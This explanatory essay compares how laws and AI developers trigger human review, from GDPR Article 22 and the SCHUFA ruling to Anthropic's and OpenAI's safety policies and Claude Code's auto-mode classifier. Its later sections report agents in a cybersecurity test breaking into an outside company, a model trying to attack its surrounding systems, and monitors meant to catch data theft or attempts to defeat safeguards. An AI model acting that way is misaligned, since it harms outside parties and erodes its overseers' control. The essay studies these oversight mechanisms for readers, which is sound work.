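Other laws choose different triggers, and some of them do require a person to see each case.

| Rule | What triggers human review | Who reviews | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 in general | No set condition | Deployer's staff | During use |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Any action based on a match | Two competent people | Before the action |
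| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Usually a request from the person affected | Staff of the organisation that decided | Usually afterwards |
| Canada's directive, levels III and IV | Every decision made with the system | A government official | Before the decision |
| California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed clinician | Before the decision |

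Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

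The word "solely" matters because an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign off whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). According to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a German bank refused a woman a loan on the basis of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

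The court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's description of banks refusing applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". The court was also concerned that if the score did not count as a decision, the applicant would lose the right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no one invokes it.

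The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having a person sign it, because a court can look at how often the human departs from the score. But the judgment gave no figure for "strongly". It probably covers a bank whose staff overturn one score in a hundred and probably doesn't cover one whose staff overturn a third, but lenders in between have to guess.

The EU and the UK are now loosening the rule. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the prohibition with permission for most automated decisions. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records and preserves the right to human intervention. It also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". A signature alone doesn't count as meaningful, but people can still dispute what does.

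The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A lender could then automate its refusals without having to show that its staff could not make them. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their position on the wider data protection reform (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the final wording of Article 22 is not settled.

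Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, uses a questionnaire instead of a list of uses. Before using a system, a department answers questions about matters such as the people affected, the data, how long the effects last, and whether they can be reversed. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. The system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, which start above 50%.

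Because the questionnaire adds up many features, a department can assess a use that no legislator thought of. However, the department also answers questions about its safeguards, and if it earns at least 80% of the available points for these, the tool deducts 15% from the impact score. A system that scores 55% would then drop from level III to level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. Letting staff override the system is one of the safeguards that earns points, so adding a human in Canada can help remove the requirement for one, whereas in the EU it doesn't change the system's tier.

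California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the narrowest of these laws and the easiest to apply. Health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, and the software may approve a request by itself, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, and only after considering the patient's history and circumstances.

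This asymmetry greatly reduces the number of reviews. If an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its software would approve 900, clinicians have to examine only the other 100, whereas a rule covering every decision would require them to examine all 1,000. The law allows some wrong approvals, on the reasonable view that a wrongful denial harms a patient more than a wrongful payment harms an insurer. The law does not cover refusals on other grounds, such as a policy's exclusion of the treatment, and it cannot by itself ensure that a hurried clinician reads the file.

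### One refused loan under two systems

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a woman's application for a loan to repair her roof, and no employee sees the application. If the bank is in the EU, the system is high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates a person's creditworthiness. The exemptions don't apply, because assessing her finances is profiling. Once the rules apply, the system must come with the oversight features in Article 14, and the bank must assign trained staff to use them, but Article 14 doesn't require any of those staff to look at her refusal.

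The GDPR gives her more protection. Because no one at the bank took part in the refusal, it is a solely automated decision, and the bank needs one of the three permitted grounds for it. If the bank relies on a contract or her consent, she can ask for a person to intervene. If an employee had signed the refusal but the bank nearly always followed an outside agency's score, the agency's scoring would count as the automated decision under the SCHUFA ruling. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to request human review whenever the credit assessment involved automated processing.

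So the refusal takes effect first, and a person looks at it only if the applicant asks. She effectively judges whether the trigger has been met. She has a strong motive to ask, but she also needs to know about the right and have the time and confidence to pursue it.

Canada's directive does not apply if the lender is a private bank. If a federal department used the same system for a public loan programme, it would first complete the questionnaire. If the system scored 55% and lacked enough safeguards to earn the deduction, it would be in level III, and an official would have to make the final decision before the department could refuse her. With the deduction, the system could refuse her without an official's involvement, but the department would still have to tell her how to challenge the decision.

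Small changes to the loan also alter the result under the AI Act, according to the Commission's draft guidelines.

| What the system assesses | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| A person seeking a mortgage or ordinary consumer credit | Yes |
| A person seeking a travel loan, if the system handles only non-essential services | No |
| A company seeking a loan, even if its owner's creditworthiness backs it | No |
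| Forged documents in a loan application | No |

The Commission leaves out travel loans because they are not essential services. A refusal might still significantly affect the applicant, and then the GDPR would protect her even though the system was outside the high-risk tier.

### How often firms cannot tell their tier

A public list is predictable only if companies can tell whether it covers them. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, collected product descriptions from the web for 628 German AI start-ups. Five language models voted on each product's risk tier, and two human reviewers checked the results. The researchers could not classify 69 of the start-ups (11%).

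Some of the difficult cases depended on where a customer would use the product. Software that predicts when factory machines need maintenance may be low-risk, but the same software might be high-risk in critical infrastructure such as wind turbines. Software that plans shifts from expected customer numbers may also be low-risk, but become high-risk if it takes account of employees' characteristics. The researchers worked from public descriptions, and the companies would know more about what their products do, so the 11% partly reflects the researchers' limited information.

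Of the start-ups that the researchers could classify, 25.4% were high-risk. They contrast this with the Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, but that estimate counts applications, not companies. The researchers gave each start-up the tier of its riskiest product or use, and the start-ups had about four uses each. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, a company with four uses would have a 25% chance of at least one high-risk use. Uses within a company tend to be alike, so the real share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%, but the study does not show that the Commission was wrong. The researchers also did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3), which would lower their figure.

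An earlier study, appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), classified 18% of systems as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and left the other 40% undecided. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. But legislators were still negotiating the Act at the time, and the systems came mainly from industry, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*. These differences may explain as much of the fall from 40% to 11% as clearer law does.

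Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people classifying their own systems. They built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act and tried it on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched the first 11 use it. Of the ten who answered a follow-up survey, only half felt confident using the tool unaided. The other 67 employees worked alone, and 21 of them (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions.

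Nine people mentioned the question asking whether other EU legislation required an independent safety assessment. Answering it can take detailed knowledge of about 20 laws. Others in the first group struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act defines differently from the EU's machinery regulation. Some also misread the questions about banned uses and considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for.

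Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but did not check whether the answers were right, so the 21 would not include a user who confidently chose the wrong tier. The employees took part before the Commission published its guidance, which may since have made some of the questions easier. But they had a purpose-built tool with definitions, examples and an expert to contact, which many small companies will not have.

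### Too broad and too narrow at once

Critics of listing trace these difficulties to a deeper fault, which is that categories group decisions by subject even though risk varies greatly within a subject. Under the draft guidelines, a public health system that checks who is eligible for breast screening and sends out invitations is high-risk, but one that identifies people who need preventive care is not, provided no one uses its output to influence access. Yet failing to identify a patient could do as much harm as failing to invite her.

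The list also misses whole kinds of damage. A coding agent that deletes a company's database is not making any of the decisions in Annex III, and the entry on credit scoring does not protect a business owner who could lose her livelihood if her company is refused a loan. The provider of an exceptionally accurate credit-scoring system also has the same duties as the provider of a mediocre one. A study for the Commission put the first-year cost of compliance for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company of 50 people.

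Defenders of listing can accept all of this. Any rule simple enough for people to know in advance will misclassify some cases, but a more flexible standard has drawbacks too. Article 22 of the GDPR uses such a standard, covering any automated decision with a "significant" effect. This let the Court of Justice extend it to credit agencies without a change in the law. But the court did so more than five years after the rule began to apply, and until then neither agencies nor borrowers could be sure whether it covered them. When a list is wrong, legislators can amend it for everyone at once, as they did with safety components in 2026.

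This reply is convincing for SB 1120, because both the insurer and the patient know when treatment is being refused as medically unnecessary. It is less convincing for the AI Act, under which a provider must decide whether its system "materially influences" a decision or whether a service is "essential". If nearly a third of trained employees with a purpose-built tool report difficulty, the Act's rules sacrifice accuracy for predictability without being as predictable as intended.

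How serious a mistake is also depends on what the category requires. Wrongly placing a system in the AI Act's high-risk tier costs the provider money but does not overload reviewers, because Article 14 does not require a review of each decision. In Canada, the same mistake would send every decision to an official. Under either law, wrongly placing a system in a low tier is worse than missing a single case, because the error repeats for every person the system assesses until someone notices.

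Legislators can reduce these problems by naming the decision as well as the field, as California did. Companies can also have people review decisions that the law doesn't list. For example, a lender that finds its travel-loan system making frequent mistakes can send doubtful refusals to its own staff without waiting for the Commission to call such loans essential.

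## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety policies

AI developers' safety policies cover decisions about an AI system, rather than decisions the system makes, such as refusing a loan or deleting a file. The developer decides whether to keep training a model, let staff use it or release it to customers. A company makes only a few such decisions a year, so reviewers do not face thousands of false alarms, though a single one can delay a product by weeks. The harm from a missed danger may be irreversible, because a developer cannot take back stolen weights, the numbers that make a model work.

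AI models can be dangerous well before they are released. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into an outside company's systems. A policy that applied only to releases would not have covered that test.

### The case for if-then commitments

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, nobody knew when a model would be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy specified safeguards for that event, so the company could prepare for it without holding back models that posed no such danger. People who disagreed about when or whether the danger would arrive could still agree on how to respond if it did.

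When it announced the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped its staff would build safeguards sooner by treating them as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies, which governments might later turn into law, and that a model reaching a threshold would give Anthropic evidence for persuading others to act.

To meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous content, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies. Safeguards still need checking once they are active. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier.

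### Why Anthropic loosened its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its safety policy now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what others do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but does not commit to following alone.

One reason was that tests no longer clearly showed how high the risk was. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

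Anthropic also said that the political climate favoured competitiveness over safety rules, and doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

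Unclear test results do not by themselves justify a weaker rule. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Decision theory supports this choice if missing a crossed threshold would do far more harm than a false alarm. The ambiguity mainly damaged the plan to persuade other companies and governments.

The argument from competition is stronger. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies will set the pace of development and the careful one will no longer be able to do useful safety research. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make this argument, and all of them may think so.

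### When Anthropic must seek an external review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. External reviewers must examine the report if it covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only the public version could not judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

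Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its public share sale, says the Trust is intended to be an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

| Does the report cover a highly capable model? | Is it significantly redacted? | External review |
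|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compulsory |
| Yes | No | Voluntary, unless the Trust requests it |
| No | Yes | Voluntary, unless the Trust requests it |
| No | No | Voluntary, unless the Trust requests it |

The redaction condition makes sense if the point of a review is to inform the public, since anyone can criticise a report that Anthropic publishes in full. But a full report can still contain mistakes that only someone with access to the company would notice. The definition also covers only what Anthropic cuts from the report, so evidence its staff never included does not count as a redaction.

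A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version and can raise concerns. The Trust can therefore declare a report significantly redacted against management's wishes, but it cannot declare a model highly capable. It can make up for this if it chooses to request a review.

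### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which counts only if:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research
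- this is also twice the fastest pace it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such contributions
- automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling
- the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power. Because progress compounds, two such years in one would be worth a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase. In general, if the normal yearly increase is a factor of *g*, the threshold is *g*².

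Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of AI progress, because experiments still have to wait for computers and many fail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

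### What an external reviewer can do

For a full review, Anthropic must send the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, redacting only what the law requires. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic.

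However, they cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model. Risk Reports do not accompany each launch, so customers may have been using a model for months before the review. They have no power to change a decision and can only make a bad one harder to defend, so they are not outside reviewers by the definition used so far.

Another clause does give people outside management a veto. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The independence of that decision depends partly on how secure the Trust is. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

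### A factor of almost two

For its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic could not rely on its usual tests of autonomous work because its models already scored near the top on most of them. It relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

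The second report, in August, covered models up to 15 July. The public version put the acceleration due to AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

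No available measurement could have settled whether the policy required a review. In METR's main analysis of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Because the true figure could have been well above or below the policy's threshold, the requirement depended on Anthropic's own judgment.

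Anthropic let METR review the section anyway, so the public got an outside opinion, but the company kept the right to redact what METR wrote. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published the same day, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to speed up.

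An earlier review of a different section had even looser terms, since Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A compulsory review under the policy would not allow a veto.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

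Anthropic's prospectus changed quickly during the autumn. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared its first three versions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October | The first version warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | An amendment acknowledged that this had already happened, and warned that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
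| 9 November | The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report published with the model, found that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment announced that Anthropic had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |
| 30 November | The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models |

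The findings of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the pace of research. The policy allows Anthropic to act on an acceleration it expects as well as one it has observed. This is sensible, since the research behind faster progress is already over by the time benchmark scores show it. But an outsider can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic did not let METR publish the company's forecasts for future models.

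The determination also exposes a flaw in the review trigger. A review is required only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, but the doubling describes the company's research as a whole. If Anthropic meets the threshold because of models it has not yet built, it is unclear under the policy whether any existing model counts as highly capable.

The determination had not led to a compulsory external review by 12 November. Anthropic had not designated any of its models as exceeding the threshold before 10 November, and on 12 November the August report was still the latest dated entry on its policy page. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. External review will be compulsory if Anthropic decides that the report covers a highly capable model and if the public version omits enough of the evidence. Anthropic may have to publish an analysis of an individual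 model before then, but the review requirement applies only to Risk Reports.

The review trigger did not require the pause in releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, attributes the pause to concern that safety measures should keep up with development. The policy requires Anthropic to delay highly capable models in two situations. The first is when it clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong protections and Anthropic's own fall short. Neither covers a close race in which some competitors lack strong protections, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

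Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes. Under one of them, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wholly inadequate. He illustrates with six generations of models, over which the waits would total only 84 days. A wait gives people time to examine a model, but it becomes an escalation only if someone must examine the model and can extend the wait.

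### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and its April 2025 version has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. The company's leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, on the advice of an internal safety group.

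In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development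 until it had the right safeguards.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI also tried it on 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, experts watched it build an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

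If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, it would have worked on Astra for another 25 days without the controls that the August finding triggered. Some protection would still have been in place, because the company was already tightening security after the Hugging Face incident. It attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to that.

OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic's policy requires review only once the company concludes that a model has crossed it. In the private version of its August report, Anthropic called it plausible that the acceleration exceeded a factor of 2, so its models would have counted as highly capable in the summer under OpenAI's standard. That standard produces more false alarms, but a company that assesses only a few models a year can handle some.

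The two policies also cover different dangers. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specifically about cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic would not have to get an external review of a model with Astra's hacking skills unless it also concluded that the model had crossed the threshold for automated research.

### Pausing when nobody can clear an alert

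OpenAI has a faster trigger for what a model does during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern.
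3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the August finding, OpenAI extended the monitoring to everything Astra does with tools.

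This trigger has all five parts of a complete trigger. It also makes doubt a reason to stop, so a team that is too busy to investigate should pause the run. Its weakness is that up to an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and an agent can delete tens of thousands of files in two minutes. Another drawback is that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored activity uses.

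The reviewers under OpenAI's framework and the people who judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release all work for the company. They had some good evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra is rated Critical and still complied with 8.5% of the cyberattack requests, so it depends heavily on other layers of protection, and the framework gives no one outside the company a veto over whether those are good enough.

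### Google DeepMind and the state laws

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, it must produce a written case that the risks are acceptable. One of its own governance bodies decides whether the case is adequate, so the decision stays within the company, as it does at OpenAI. Large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research can also require such a case.

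State laws add triggers that a developer cannot rewrite. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

These triggers depend on what has happened rather than on what a model could do. In California, a critical safety incident includes a death or injury that results from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of a model. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Neither Astra's Critical rating nor Anthropic's November determination would qualify by itself. A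 break-in like the one in the Hugging Face incident might not qualify either, if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive its developer.

Incident reporting gives the state independent information, but usually after the damage has occurred. It also depends on the developer recognising the incident, and it does not oblige the developer to wait for permission before continuing.

### Vague thresholds and self-judgment

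Critics of capability thresholds say they are too vague to bind anyone. Anthropic partly agrees, and acknowledges that its threshold for automated research has been hard to define in practice. But it argues that precise tests go out of date. In 2024 it stopped committing to particular tests in advance because they might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Models have since reached the top of the scale on many of its benchmarks.

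This is a good argument against writing a test score into the policy, but the policy should still say what to do when the evidence is unclear. However accurate its measurements are, a developer can decide in advance to treat a model as over the threshold until someone shows otherwise.

Critics also object that the people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold are the ones who would lose most from a delay. Developers can reply that employees may report breaches, that evaluators with standing access now work inside some companies, and that companies sometimes conclude that their own models have crossed a threshold. For example, OpenAI rated its own model Critical, and Anthropic declared its threshold met while trying to sell shares.

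Both findings were candid, but neither forced the company that made it to give up a product. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release on the day it confirmed the rating. Anthropic's policy links its threshold to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, alignment assessments and external review, but it requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. Developers have yet to show that they would make the same finding if it meant abandoning a model. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but that promise depends on what the company's leaders believe, and it does not specify any evidence that would oblige them to act.

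### Moving the line as models approach it

Developers can also rewrite a threshold just before a model reaches it. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April 2026 and again on 8 July, a week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Similarly, Anthropic excluded protection against malicious insiders from a security standard in May 2025, the same month it began applying the standard to its models.

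Anthropic gave a reason for each change. In 2025 it argued that the standard addressed dangers that did not depend much on insiders stealing a model. In 2026 it argued that the threshold should capture self-reinforcing AI progress, and that a steady overall pace might just continue. It also publishes and explains every revision, so critics can notice the timing. Even with the July wording, the company declared the threshold met four months later.

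Developers naturally tend to notice problems with a threshold's definition only when a model approaches the threshold. But that is also when they have the most to gain from loosening it, and outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse. Anthropic's board approves changes to its safety policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can object but has no direct veto. Requiring the Trust's consent to loosen a threshold, or applying the looser wording only to models trained afterwards, would let the company correct mistakes without immediately benefiting from the change.

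## Asking for approval before particular actions

A released agent mostly does harmless things, and the harm it does comes from particular acts, such as paying the wrong supplier, emailing the wrong person or deleting a colleague's branch. Designers of AI products therefore ask for approval just before such an act, when the user can read the amount, the recipient or the exact command. The user only has to say whether a payment is the one they wanted, whereas a legislator has to judge a whole class of uses in advance and a developer assessing a new model has to predict what people will do with it.

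The user is best placed to answer that question but is also the least independent reviewer. Some products let an organisation limit what users can approve. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, an administrator's rules override the user's, according to Google's *Policy engine*. But when an action needs approval, the request normally goes to the user, as it does by default in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

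### Three ways to decide when to ask

In the simplest design, the AI asks for approval before every change. By default, Gemini CLI reads and searches files freely but asks before it writes a file or runs a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). If nobody is there to answer, it treats the request as refused. Claude Code used to work in much the same way, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains.

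This design doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which changes are dangerous, but running a harmless test produces the same prompt as wiping a disk. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all the prompts they see, and some switch the prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

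In a second design, the agent asks for approval only before listed kinds of action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes an early browser agent that asked for confirmation before critical actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers whose agents click and type on a screen, has one of the fullest lists, including payments, messages, new accounts, changes to files and health records, and acceptance of legal terms.

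Google's sample instructions also have the agent do all the preparation first and ask for approval just before the final, irreversible step. For a bank transfer, the agent opens the payment page, enters the recipient and the amount, and waits for the user's approval before pressing "Send". The user then checks a completed form, where a wrong digit is visible, instead of a plan to fill one in. Some preparation is itself risky, so the instructions also require confirmation before the agent logs in to an account or downloads a file.

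The system still has to recognise when an action requires approval. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two methods in Google's browser. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, ordinary software compares the address with a fixed list, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause".

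Lists of actions that need approval also tend to grow. Google's sample instructions cover cookie banners, so an agent comparing prices at ten shops might ask about ten banners before it reaches the one payment that matters.

The third design has a classifier decide what to stop. Chrome uses one alongside its list. This second model receives a description of the proposed action but not the web page, and it vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Codex users can have a second agent review approval requests for them. Claude Code has gone furthest, with a classifier now replacing most approval prompts by default, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

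### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the classifier-based setting auto mode. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or organisation has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. It lets through actions that change nothing, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo later. Edits to certain protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, don't get this exemption.
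3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and the use of outside services. A fast first stage answers yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the fast stage flags the action, a second stage examines the same information, reasons about it and makes the decision.

The classifier works from block rules written in ordinary English. In March 2026 Anthropic had more than twenty, in four groups.

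| Group | Examples of blocked actions |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Trusting unknown things | Running code from an outside repository, searching for usable passwords |
| Avoiding review or affecting others | Releasing software to customers, changing jobs the agent did not create |

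These rules apply to what an action does, however the agent words it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. It also treats a chain of commands as one action.

Anthropic keeps adjusting the rules. In March, the last group included pushing changes directly to a repository's main branch. The current defaults allow this for the repository the user is working in, although they still block pushes that overwrite history. Karakun, which no longer lets agents push to main, would now have to add its own rule to block this.

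### How the classifier reads consent

Anthropic divides the block rules into hard and soft ones. Nothing in the conversation can override a hard rule, but an action that matches a soft rule can still go ahead if it falls under a listed exception or the user specifically requests it. The built-in hard rule covers sending sensitive data outside. Force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, falls under a soft rule. A user can authorise it by asking to "force-push this branch", but a request to "clean up the repo" isn't specific enough.

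According to Anthropic's current documentation, users should name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Telling the agent "you can force-push" without naming a branch leaves the block in place. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new one. The classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction to go ahead.

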